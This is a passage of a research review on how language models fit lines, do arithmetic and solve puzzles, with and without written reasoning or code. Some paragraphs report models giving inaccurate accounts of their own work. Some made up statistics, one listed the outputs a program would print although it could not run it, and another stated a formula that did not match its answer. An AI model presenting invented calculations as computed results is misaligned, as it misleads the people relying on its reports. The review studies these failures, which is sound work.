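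Nafar and colleagues object that simple, familiar expressions can closely approximate the new functions, and suggest a straight line for this one. But the waves move the output up to about 13 away from the line *y* = *x*, so a straight line isn't a close approximation. Interpolation better explains the models' success. With 50 noiseless examples, neighbouring inputs are only about 2 apart on average, so a model can get close to the curve from nearby points without finding the formula. For an input of 31.34, Claude 3 Opus answered 30.91, close to the correct 30.86, but it answered 40.69 when it first wrote out a straight-line fit. The waves nearly cancel at that input, so repeating the input would also have given a good answer.

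Nafar and colleagues suspect that models can recognise real datasets from the numbers alone. In two of their three datasets, adding unnamed inputs improved the models' predictions by amounts that didn't match the inputs' importance. The exception was the admissions data, which they considered least likely to be in the training text. This evidence is indirect, since the mismatch could also arise if a model uses the inputs differently from the standard methods that measured their importance.

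Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. Six of their datasets came out after the training cutoffs of all five models. With five examples, the language models as a group had lower percentage errors than the standard methods on all six.

### Sensitivity to names, order and format

Linear regression gives the same prediction whatever the order of the examples or the names of the inputs, but a language model's prediction often changes with either. Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, gave GPT-4o-mini examples of a linear rule with ten inputs and a little noise. With ten examples, the model missed by 0.92 on average, compared with 1.53 for always predicting the average. Linear regression missed by 0.08, though it had 4,000 examples. The model still missed by 0.93 when it had 500 examples, which are plenty for estimating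 ten coefficients.

Liu and colleagues then made changes that should not affect the predictions. Renaming the inputs, for example from "X0" to "First_Variable", changed the average miss with ten examples by 26% or 82%, depending on how they had generated the inputs. Reversing the order of ten examples changed it by 34% in one test. A second model, Llama-3-8B, gave more attention to the first and last examples than to those in the middle, which may explain part of the order effect. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent.

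The order of the examples can also suggest a false pattern. When Nafar and colleagues sorted the examples by output, accuracy fell, and it fell more with 100 examples than with 10. Predictions shifted up when the outputs were in ascending order and down when they were in descending order, as if the models were partly continuing the sequence.

Predictions far from the examples are also hard to interpret. Lei and Cooper found that models can follow a trend, such as a straight line or a steady rise, even when the prompt contains no examples. Their main tests used inputs between −5 and 5, but some of these trends continued to inputs as large as 10,000. A prediction that lies on a sensible line may therefore come partly from a tendency the model has without any examples. Telling the model the wrong type of function also made its predictions worse, even though the examples stayed the same.

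### How to test for an exact fit

A good prediction is weak evidence that a model has fitted the best line, because it could also come from interpolation, a remembered relationship or a rough rule that happens to work at that input. Tests can distinguish these explanations by using cases where they lead to different answers.

One way to test whether a model has computed the best line is to ask for predictions at several inputs, including distant ones, in separate requests. In the earlier example with inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and outputs of 2, 3 and 7, the best line and the rule "double the input and add 1" agree at an input of 4, but at 100 the line gives 249 and the rule gives 201. Researchers should also compare the model's answers with the best line's predictions as well as the true outputs. The two differ in noisy data, and a model whose answers are closer to the true outputs than the line's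 predictions are has not computed that line.

A more sensitive test changes one example at a time. If the third output rises from 7 to 8, the best line's prediction for an input of 4 rises by 4/3, to about 10.3. If the first output rises from 2 to 3, the prediction falls by 2/3, to about 8.3. Copying the nearest example would raise the prediction by 1 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Changing the order of the examples should not affect the prediction. To detect recall, researchers can replace the names with neutral ones or swap them, as Ma and colleagues did.

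A model that passed all these tests would predict like a least-squares fit, but it might not represent a slope and an intercept internally. Researchers would have to look for them in its activations, using the kinds of interventions they use for addition.

The rule a model states may have nothing to do with its prediction, so asking for the rule is not enough. On one Friedman #2 problem, Claude 3 Opus wrote out a linear formula and gave its result as 436.60. The true output was 434.54, so the prediction was off by less than 0.5%. But the formula gives about 3,616 when evaluated correctly.

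## Fitting a line with the work written out

A model that can write before it answers can calculate the best-fitting line instead of guessing it. It can use the same formulas as a spreadsheet, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. But the calculation is long, and some small mistakes in it cause large errors in the line.

### The least-squares formulas

For *n* points, the line with the lowest squared error has this slope *b* and intercept *a*:

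*b* = (*n*Σ*xy* − Σ*x* × Σ*y*) / (*n*Σ*x*² − (Σ*x*)²)

*a* = Σ*y*/*n* − *b* × Σ*x*/*n*

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the points", so Σ*xy* is the total of every *x* multiplied by its own *y*. The table below works out the four totals for five points.

| | *x* | *y* | *xy* | *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 1.2 | 7.9 | 9.48 | 1.44 |
| | 2.7 | 11.6 | 31.32 | 7.29 |
| | 3.1 | 13.8 | 42.78 | 9.61 |
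| | 4.6 | 17.5 | 80.50 | 21.16 |
| | 5.4 | 20.7 | 111.78 | 29.16 |
| Total | 17.0 | 71.5 | 275.86 | 68.66 |

With these totals, the slope is

(5 × 275.86 − 17.0 × 71.5) / (5 × 68.66 − 17.0²) = (1,379.3 − 1,215.5) / (343.3 − 289.0) = 163.8 / 54.3 ≈ 3.017.

The averages of *x* and *y* are 3.4 and 14.3, so the intercept is 14.3 − 3.0166 × 3.4 ≈ 4.044. At *x* = 7, the line predicts 25.16.

The four totals take 10 multiplications and 16 additions, the slope takes 7 more operations, and the intercept takes 4. That makes 37 operations for five points. Fitting *n* points takes 6*n* + 7 operations, so 50 points take 307. At an error rate of 0.001 per operation, the compounding formula gives a 74% chance of finishing all 307 without an error. The real chance could well be lower, since an operation like 5.4 × 20.7 takes several written steps.

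### How a small slip grows

Suppose the model writes 5.4 × 20.7 = 117.78 instead of 111.78 and does everything else correctly. Σ*xy* becomes 281.86, which is 2.2% too high. But the slope becomes 3.569, which is 18% too high, and the prediction at *x* = 7 becomes 27.15.

The slip grows in percentage terms because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Multiplying Σ*xy* by 5 turns the error of 6 into an error of 30, which is 2.2% of 1,379.3. Subtracting 1,215.5 leaves the error unchanged but reduces the total to 163.8, so the error is now 18% of it. A percentage error in Σ*xy* grows by a factor of *n*Σ*xy* / (*n*Σ*xy* − Σ*x* × Σ*y*), which is 8.4 for these points. In Bolton and colleagues' multiplication tests, one small model's wrong products were off by 1.1% on average. An error that large in Σ*xy* would change this slope by 9%.

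The bottom of the fraction has the same weakness. If the model wrote 5.4² as 26.16 instead of 29.16, Σ*x*² would be 4.4% too low and the slope 38% too high.

The problem gets worse when the data lie far from zero compared with their spread. Suppose the *x* values were dates, such as 2001.2 and 2002.7, so that each was larger by 2,000. The best slope would be the same, but the factor would rise from 8.4 to about 4,400, and an error of 0.01% in Σ*xy* would change the slope by 44%.

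The predictions are more accurate than the slope, at least near the data. The formula for the intercept makes the line pass through the average point, (3.4, 14.3), whatever the slope is. The prediction error at any other *x* is the error in the slope times the distance from 3.4, so it is about 2 at *x* = 7.

### Centring the data first

A model can avoid the dangerous subtraction by centring the data, which means subtracting the average from every value before multiplying anything. The *x* values become −2.2, −0.7, −0.3, 1.2 and 2.0, and the *y* values become −6.4, −2.7, −0.5, 3.2 and 6.4. The slope is then the total of the products divided by the total of the squared *x* values:

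(14.08 + 1.89 + 0.15 + 3.84 + 12.80) / (4.84 + 0.49 + 0.09 + 1.44 + 4.00) = 32.76 / 10.86 ≈ 3.017.

An error of 2.2% in the top total now changes the slope by 2.2%. Centring doesn't prevent every slip. If the model wrote the last product as 18.80 instead of 12.80, it would again be off by 6, and the slope would again be 3.569. Centring helps by making the numbers smaller, so there are fewer digits to get wrong in 2.0 × 6.4 than in 5.4 × 20.7. An error of the same proportion as the earlier slip, 5.4% of the product, would change the slope by only 2.1%. The centred values can also be checked, because each set must add up to zero.

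Centring lengthens the calculation to 8*n* + 1 operations, or 41 for five points and 401 for 50. Most of the extra operations are easy subtractions, so centring is probably worthwhile.

### The Curse of CoT

Writing out the steps lets a model carry out these formulas, but when the model hasn't been given a formula, writing can also lead it to replace a good guess with a bad rule. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect in 16 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 8,594 puzzles from nine collections. Each puzzle shows a few inputs and outputs that follow an exact rule, and the model must give the output for a new input. Some rules transform grids of symbols, some translate sentences into an invented language, and those in the List Function collection turn lists of whole numbers into other lists.

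Models got about 30% of the puzzles right when they answered directly and about 25% when they wrote out their reasoning first. On List Function, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 38.8%, and only DeepSeek-V3 did better with reasoning. More elaborate prompts lowered accuracy further. Average accuracy with a prompt to imagine three experts working through the problem together was 9.6 points below that of direct answers. On the two collections where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap between direct answers and written reasoning widened as the number increased from 3 to 15.

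Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models struggling to state the rule. When the researchers tested the two steps separately, models were worse at finding a rule from examples than at applying the correct rule. Yet models often stated a wrong rule and then gave the right answer. In one List Function puzzle, the rule was to keep everything after the first 0. Llama-3.1-405B wrote a program that compared neighbouring numbers and would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

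The researchers argue that the model also makes an implicit guess, much as it does when answering directly, and that the weak explicit rule interferes with this guess. Among the correct List Function answers they analyzed, the stated rule was wrong and a direct answer was right 7.5 times as often as the reverse. This evidence is indirect because the direct answer came from a separate run. The model might also have been applying a better rule than the one it stated.

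Part of the damage came from putting text between the examples and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, their accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two collections irrelevant text did less harm than the models' own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, finding that reasoning models did consistently worse than ordinary ones on hidden rules. Zheng and colleagues also tried three reasoning models on three of the collections. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, averaged 26.8%, while four ordinary models answering directly averaged between 22.5% and 28.4% with outputs a small fraction as long.

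These results are out of date, at least for grid puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that the most capable reasoning models now get nearly all of ARC, one of the nine collections, right. The improvement seems to come from reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored only 51.0% at medium reasoning effort and 25.0% at low effort. So the "curse" looks more like a weakness of short written reasoning in early 2025 models than of written reasoning in general.

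### From puzzles to numerical data

None of the nine collections involves fitting a rule to measurements, so it isn't obvious that the result carries over. Someone who asks for the best straight line has already supplied the rule, so the model doesn't have to do the step that was hardest for models in the puzzles. The remaining work is mostly arithmetic, where written steps usually help. The puzzles are a better guide to cases where the model must determine whether the data follow a line, a curve or a wave.

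Scoring also differs, because a prediction from data can be nearly right, while a puzzle answer is either right or wrong. In tests by Akata and colleagues, direct predictions were often close to an ideal learner's, so one slip like 117.78 may be enough to make a written fit less accurate than a direct prediction.

Researchers don't appear to have tested this by having models write out least-squares fits and checking each line of the work. In the closest recent parallel, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 sort points into groups without tools. In each of 20 tasks, the groups formed a pattern on a plane, such as stripes, rings or spirals. The model saw 160 labelled points, labelled 40 new ones, and stated its rule in words and as a line of code, which the researchers ran to see what labels the rule implied.

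In 6 tasks, both the labels and the rule matched the pattern. In 4, the labels were largely right but the rule was wrong, and in the other 10 both were wrong. The paper reports no task in which the rule was right and the labels were wrong, so the mismatch was in the same direction as in the puzzles. The sample is small, and the researchers judged the matches by eye. The reply format also put the labels before the rule, so the model may have made up the rule afterwards, in which case the rule could not have interfered with the labels.

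When Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the model with standard methods on the same 20 patterns, its labels agreed 91.0% of the time with a method that copies the label of the nearest example. This suggests the model was judging by nearby points rather than a formula.

That approach stopped working when the data had more columns. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added, and with about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always choosing the most common group. It could still read the tables, since it easily found and copied a column that contained the answers, even among 60 others. It also failed on data with many columns that a simple linear rule would have separated perfectly.

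The paper leaves the cause open, but the amount of arithmetic may be part of it. A least-squares fit to that linear dataset, with 32 inputs and 120 examples, needs 67,200 multiplications just to compute the totals it starts from. The model could write at most 16,000 tokens, so it must have been doing something that took less arithmetic.

There is also evidence that reasoning can improve numerical predictions. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (2025) describes Time-R1, a model trained to reason before it forecasts a series of measurements. The researchers replaced its reasoning with text written for a different series, or reversed the conclusions so that a rising trend became a falling one. Both changes made the forecasts worse on three datasets, as did training a version to forecast without reasoning. Time-R1's reasoning therefore affected its forecasts, but its developers had rewarded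 it for reasoning of this kind, so an ordinary chatbot may behave differently.

### Choosing the wrong kind of rule

A model can get a written fit wrong before it does any arithmetic by choosing the wrong kind of function. Claude 3 Opus did this when it fitted a straight line to wavy data. Checking the multiplication won't reveal this error.

Models may favour rules that are too simple. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* reconstructed models' wrong ARC answers as programs and found that these were shorter than the programs for correct answers, especially in the set-ups that scored worst. In *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025), reasoning models forecasting time series considered options such as repeating the last season or extending the trend, and sometimes wrote that their approach lacked complex statistical methods.

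One way to isolate this kind of error is to ask the model only for the form of the rule. *Synthesizing Physics Formulae with Transformers* (2026) gives a model 30 rows of data and asks for a formula with placeholders such as c0 and c1 for the coefficients. The prompt tells the model not to guess the coefficients, because an optimisation program fits them afterwards. If the program has found good coefficients and the formula still fits badly, the form is wrong.

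Models still make errors when they are given the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports that models doing medical calculations sometimes recalled a different version of a formula from the one the test expected, took values from the wrong hospital visit, or got powers and logarithms of decimals slightly wrong. Giving the models the formulas almost eliminated the first kind of error. With the best prompt, GLM-4.6V still got 18.0% of the calculations wrong, mostly because it misread the inputs or made arithmetic errors.

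### Describing a change without making it

In forecasting, models often explain correctly what should happen to the numbers but then produce a forecast that doesn't match their explanation. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this the "Execution Gap" in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*. They used 71 forecasting tasks in which the text contains information that the numbers lack. In one task, a series drops to 0 during maintenance, and a good forecast should ignore those zeros and continue the underlying pattern.

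Each model first explained how the text should affect the forecast, then gave the forecast. Three language models judged the explanations against reference answers, and human annotators agreed with their verdicts more than 90% of the time. The researchers counted an explanation as successfully applied only if the text at least halved the forecast error in the part of the series it concerned. Small models often explained the effect correctly without meeting that standard. Larger models did better, but the gap between explaining the effect and applying it persisted even in the leading models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

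A threshold of one half is strict, so some of these failures may be forecasts that moved in the right direction but not far enough. *TFRBench* (2026), another forecasting test, scores this case separately, as "Direction matches but magnitude is off." Writing that sales will rise in December is also easier than working out by how much. The gap is consistent with an execution error, but the model may never have had a procedure for turning its explanation into numbers.

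### Stopping too soon

A model that improves its line in rounds can stop too early even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose it fits the five points by gradient descent, starting from a slope and intercept of 0, with a step size that suits the steepest direction. After ten rounds, the line is roughly 3.72*x* + 1.25. The slope is still 23% too high, and the prediction at *x* = 7 is 27.3 instead of 25.16. But the calculation looks finished, because the squared error has fallen by more than 99% and another round would change the slope by less than 0.01.

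Progress is slow because raising the slope and lowering the intercept have nearly opposite effects on the predictions at these points, so doing both barely changes the squared error. Centring removes this problem too. With centred data and a step size chosen the same way, the first round gives the correct slope and the correct prediction of 25.16.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* treats the decision about when to stop as a separate source of error, alongside asking the wrong intermediate question and answering it badly. More rounds of reasoning do not always help, since they can lead to the overthinking that Takanami and Pehlevan describe.

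### Estimates that look like calculations

A model can also write a slope of 3.1 beneath the formulas without having calculated the totals. The number may be a good estimate, but a reader who doesn't redo the work can't tell whether the model calculated it. *TimeSage-MT* (2026), a test of time-series analysis, found that even leading models often made up numbers or statistics when they could not run code, and that these affected their conclusions and recommendations. In one conversation that O'Brien and colleagues examined, the assistant wrote a program to compute correlations, which use the same kinds of totals as a slope. It then listed values that it said the program would output, although it could not run the program.

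An estimate of this kind can still be useful if people treat it as an estimate. In *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed a regression model to predict whether a language model would solve a given problem, but one of their tests had only 30 problems, too few to train on. They asked Gemini 3 Flash for the probability instead, which they describe as judging meaning rather than fitting a curve. Their method compares each guess with the average of other guesses about the same problem, so a consistent overestimate cancels out. They also found Gemini more reliable without worked examples, which it tended to follow too closely.

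### Checking a written fit

The simplest check is to put one of the original points back into the line. This catches large errors, such as the one in Claude 3 Opus's formula for Friedman #2, but is less likely to catch the 117.78 slip. At *x* = 5.4 the resulting line gives 21.44, which is close enough to the true value of 20.7 to pass for ordinary noise. The error is easier to see at the other end, where the line gives 6.45 instead of 7.9 at *x* = 1.2. Checking a point near the average would help very little, because the correct and incorrect lines both pass through (3.4, 14.3).

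It also helps to estimate the slope from the two end points. Here that gives (20.7 − 7.9) / (5.4 − 1.2) ≈ 3.05, which is close to 3.017 and makes 3.569 look suspicious.

A fuller check uses the residuals, which are the actual outputs minus the line's outputs.

| *x* | Residual, correct line | Residual, line with the slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| 2.7 | −0.59 | −0.20 |
| 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
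| 4.6 | −0.42 | −1.08 |
| 5.4 | 0.37 | −0.74 |
| Sum | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum after multiplying each by its *x* | 0.00 | −6.00 |

The residuals of a least-squares line must add up to zero, apart from rounding. The incorrect line's residuals do too, because the intercept formula makes them add up to zero for any slope. Checking the sum can therefore reveal a mistake in the intercept but not one in the slope. For example, if the model had written the intercept as 4.444 instead of 4.044, the sum would have been −2.

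The test for the slope is that the residuals, each multiplied by its *x*, must also add up to zero. For the line with the slip, they add up to −6, the negative of the amount by which the model overstated 5.4 × 20.7. A line that passes both tests is the least-squares line for those points.

A line may be the wrong kind of rule for the data even if the arithmetic is accurate. If the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the data probably follow a curve.

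Asking for every residual is better than asking for a statement that they add up to zero, because a model can write that statement without calculating anything. The two sums take 6*n* − 2 operations, or 298 for 50 points, which is nearly as many as the fit itself. A model that does the check in prose therefore has almost as many chances to make a mistake as it had when fitting the line.

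## The same problems answered in prose and in code

A model can avoid most arithmetic slips by writing a program for an interpreter to run. Researchers can therefore learn something about why an answer is wrong by having a model solve the same problem once in prose and once in code.

### Program-aided prompting

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model read a word problem and write a program instead of solving it step by step in prose. A Python interpreter then ran the program and returned the answer. For the worker who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, the model would write `print(12 * 50 / 60)` and the interpreter would return 10. On a collection of school word problems, OpenAI's Codex using this method scored 15 percentage points higher than Google's much larger PaLM, which wrote out its steps. Because the two models differ, the interpreter may not account for the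 whole difference in scores.

An interpreter runs a program but doesn't check whether it answers the question. If the model forgets to convert minutes to hours and writes `print(12 * 50)`, the interpreter returns 600. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that program-aided methods in general don't catch mistakes made in turning the problem into code. Using code should remove most execution errors but leave the method errors.

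### AtmosCoder-Bench

The most detailed recent comparison comes from atmospheric science. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 436 problems from 13 textbooks and published them in August 2026 as AtmosCoder-Bench, partly to catch models that claim to have run a calculation when they haven't.

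In one problem, a wind of 4 metres per second blows along a city 13 km long, and the air over the city is well mixed up to a height of 1.5 km. The incoming air contains 10 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, and each square metre of the city adds 4.5 micrograms per second. The concentration over the city is 10 + 4.5 × 13,000 / (4 × 1,500) = 19.75 micrograms per cubic metre. The problem doesn't include the formula, so the model has to recall or derive it.

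Under the code protocol, the model wrote a Python function, and the researchers' software ran it and marked the number it returned. Under the prose protocol, the model worked through the problem in text and reported its final numbers with their units. A problem counted as solved only if every number was within 5% of the reference answer. If a program didn't run or a reply contained no final answer, the model could try again, up to a total of five attempts, but it couldn't retry a wrong answer. The researchers ran every set-up on the whole collection three times.

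In code, the scores of the 16 main set-ups ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on. Ran and colleagues ran six of these set-ups under both protocols:

| Model | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning on | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning on | 88.5% | 85.5% |
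| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning off | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning off | 79.4% | 80.3% |

The two protocols never differed by more than about 3 points, and two of the set-ups did slightly better in prose. About half a point of GPT-5.5's gap comes from reaching the output limit before giving an answer, not from arithmetic. This happened in seven attempts at the three longest problems.

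Code seems to have helped so little because the calculations are short. With an error rate of 0.001 per operation, a model would complete 20 operations without an error 98% of the time. The prose protocol also let the models write out their working even with reasoning switched off, so none had to answer without showing steps. The 5% tolerance also hides small errors.

Writing code can also lower a model's accuracy if the model is bad at it. ClimateGPT-13B, a model adapted for climate science, scored 3.7% in prose and 0.8% in code. Qwen-3.5-9B's score fell from 63.4% to 52.7% when prompted to write only code, with no reasoning first, mainly because more of its programs failed to run.

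### What running the program fixed

The advantages of code were clearer in token use and in a few kinds of problem. Over a full run, prose used about 1.5 times as many tokens as code. Even the longest problem, with 11 parts, took fewer than 40 lines of Python.

Code suits problems that need many rounds of the same calculation. One problem asks for the diameter of a particle that has two electric charges and the same electrical mobility as a 100-nanometre particle with one charge. The formula contains a correction that depends on the unknown diameter, so one way to solve it is to guess a diameter, calculate the correction, use it to get a new diameter, and repeat. Starting from 200 nanometres, this gives about 130, 167, 144 and 157, and eventually settles near 151.6.

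In one set of prose runs, GPT-5.5 with reasoning off answered 178.7 and DeepSeek-V4-flash with reasoning on answered 161.8, both without any real iteration. Qwen-3.6-27B mentioned iterating but didn't do it, and answered 160. Only GPT-5.5 with reasoning on got close enough, with 151.7. A program can repeat the step a hundred times without using more tokens. Some prose runs didn't stop early, though, and some programs were wrong. Over 18 runs of each kind, the models solved the problem 12 times in prose and 13 times in code.

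The difference was larger in a problem about water vapour near a cloud droplet. Vapour flows from where there is more of it to where there is less, so the formula for the flow has a minus sign. Prose answers often gave the formula correctly, then switched to "calculating the magnitude" and reported a positive number. The answer kept the minus sign in 6 of 18 prose runs and 14 of 18 code runs. In a program, the line that contains the formula usually also computes the answer, so the calculation is less likely to differ from the formula.

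### What code did not fix

Code can't help a model that uses the wrong formula. In another problem, the task is to find how far a layer of air must rise before fog forms. The air starts about 6.1 degrees warmer than its dew point, the temperature at which its moisture condenses. Rising air cools by 9.8 degrees per kilometre, but its dew point also falls by about 2 degrees per kilometre. The gap therefore closes at about 8 degrees per kilometre, and fog forms at 0.76 km. A model that leaves out the falling dew point divides by 9.8 and gets 0.62 km.

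GPT-5.5 with reasoning off got this wrong in all three prose runs and right in all three code runs, where it searched numerically for the height at which the air becomes saturated. Asking for a program therefore sometimes led a model to use a better method. But Qwen-3.6-27B with reasoning off used the wrong formula in its program too. Ran and colleagues conclude that the two protocols give different results only when a model already has the right method, and that switching to code doesn't correct a wrong method.

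The spread of wrong answers also suggests what caused them. On a problem about the effective strength of gravity, 27 of 48 code runs returned the same wrong value. Random slips wouldn't produce the same value so often, so the runs almost certainly shared a method error. On another hard problem, the 36 wrong answers were spread over more than forty orders of magnitude and no wrong value except zero appeared twice, so those models seem to have had no stable method.

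Ran and colleagues tested whether models notice when a familiar method no longer applies. They changed one detail in each of 67 problems so that the usual method gave a wrong answer, which they calculated in advance. When a model had solved the original problem, it failed the altered one between 3% and 36% of the time, and weaker models failed more often. The hardest changes pushed an approximation outside the range where it is valid. In the clearest case, seven of nine set-ups returned exactly the predicted wrong answer. The best models may fail more often than these rates suggest, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 changes and the researchers kept only altered problems that a leading model could solve.

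A problem about smoke spreading on a "totally overcast night" combined several of these difficulties, and only 2 of 48 runs solved it. DeepSeek-V4-pro assumed that night air must be stable, although heavy cloud keeps the ground from cooling and makes the air neutral. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on used a different set of coefficients from the one the problem named. Code containing either mistake would still run without an error message.

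### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The textbook problems are short. The best-known argument about longer calculations without code began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. A simple method is to move everything except the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, then move the rest on top of it. With *n* disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross the river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own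 agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues had models solve puzzles by writing out every move, and a program checked each one. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without reasoning, and tested o3-mini. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models started to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

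Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Performance still collapsed at about the same problem size. The researchers took this as a sign that the models have trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

### The objections

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the test itself had caused many of the failures. According to Lawsen, Claude Opus did most of the writing. An early version contained calculation errors. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the reply an "error-ridden joke", but one of its objections was clearly right. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and the Apple test had marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles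 from a revised version, but they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000, but a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stopped because they predicted that the answer would be too long. Some did write that they would stop to save space. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so with ten. Stopping to save space would leave a list unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move.

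Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. The models could write the method as code, but they may have remembered the program, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, pointed out that small errors compound. A model that gets 99.99% of its moves right would complete all 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But compounding at a fixed error rate can't explain failures at move 40. If the models averaged one mistake every 40 moves whatever the size of the puzzle, they would finish five disks, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished five disks. It also got through more than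 100 moves with ten disks, yet failed before move 50 with twelve, so its error rate must have depended on the size of the puzzle, even near the start.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length objection directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then gave it the new position and asked for the next few. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at about eight disks. Splitting up the task avoids long answers but may add another difficulty, because the model has to work out from each position how far through the recipe it is. On River Crossing, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst on puzzles with only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves far fewer ways to succeed. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

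### The puzzles with tools

Apple's test didn't let models run code. Shojaee and colleagues defend this by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it, so that the teacher can see what they understand. They add that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training text, so a correct program would reveal little.

In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) tested models on the same four puzzles but gave them either a Python interpreter or a scratchpad, in which a model could save its progress and continue in a new reply. With tools, reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty, and they solved some River Crossing and block puzzles that they had been unable to solve before. There were still some puzzles that neither kind of model could solve.

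Khan and colleagues found that the same tool could help one model much more than another. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five pairs by using a program to search the possible moves. With 20 pairs there were too many moves to search, and both models began with a faulty plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and presented an invalid solution, while o4-mini simulated its plan, detected the failure, and switched to a plan that worked. These results come from individual sessions and don't measure success rates, but an interpreter can't prevent mistakes like GPT-4o's.

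A model can also benefit from outside checks without handing over the whole calculation. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles when it had to give the solution at once, and 56.0% when it could check its progress and correct mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved much less, from 28.6% to 33.3%.

### A long calculation with and without code

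Code makes the largest difference in a task where the method stays the same and only the amount of work grows. The task, from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), uses a hidden rule that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. The rule has many small terms, each of which is on or off for a given row, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model gets the terms found so far, along with 32 rows and their outputs, and must identify the next term. It has to work out which known terms are on in each row and cancel their combined effect. A random guess is right once in 220 tries.

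Koplow and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort:

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors. Even if they count as failures, Sol scores 88% with code, compared with 1% in prose.

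In a test by Koplow and colleagues, two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models benefited from running code, rather than from writing it to organise their reasoning. Each model first solved a step with 31 known terms by writing and running a program. The researchers left that program and its output in the conversation, switched off the interpreter, and asked for the next step. Even with the working program available and three chances to revise, both models were right less than 1% of the time.

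### Three readings of failure without tools

Some people have concluded from failures like these that the model lacks the procedure, others that it has the procedure but carries it out unreliably, and others that the test forbids the normal means of calculation.

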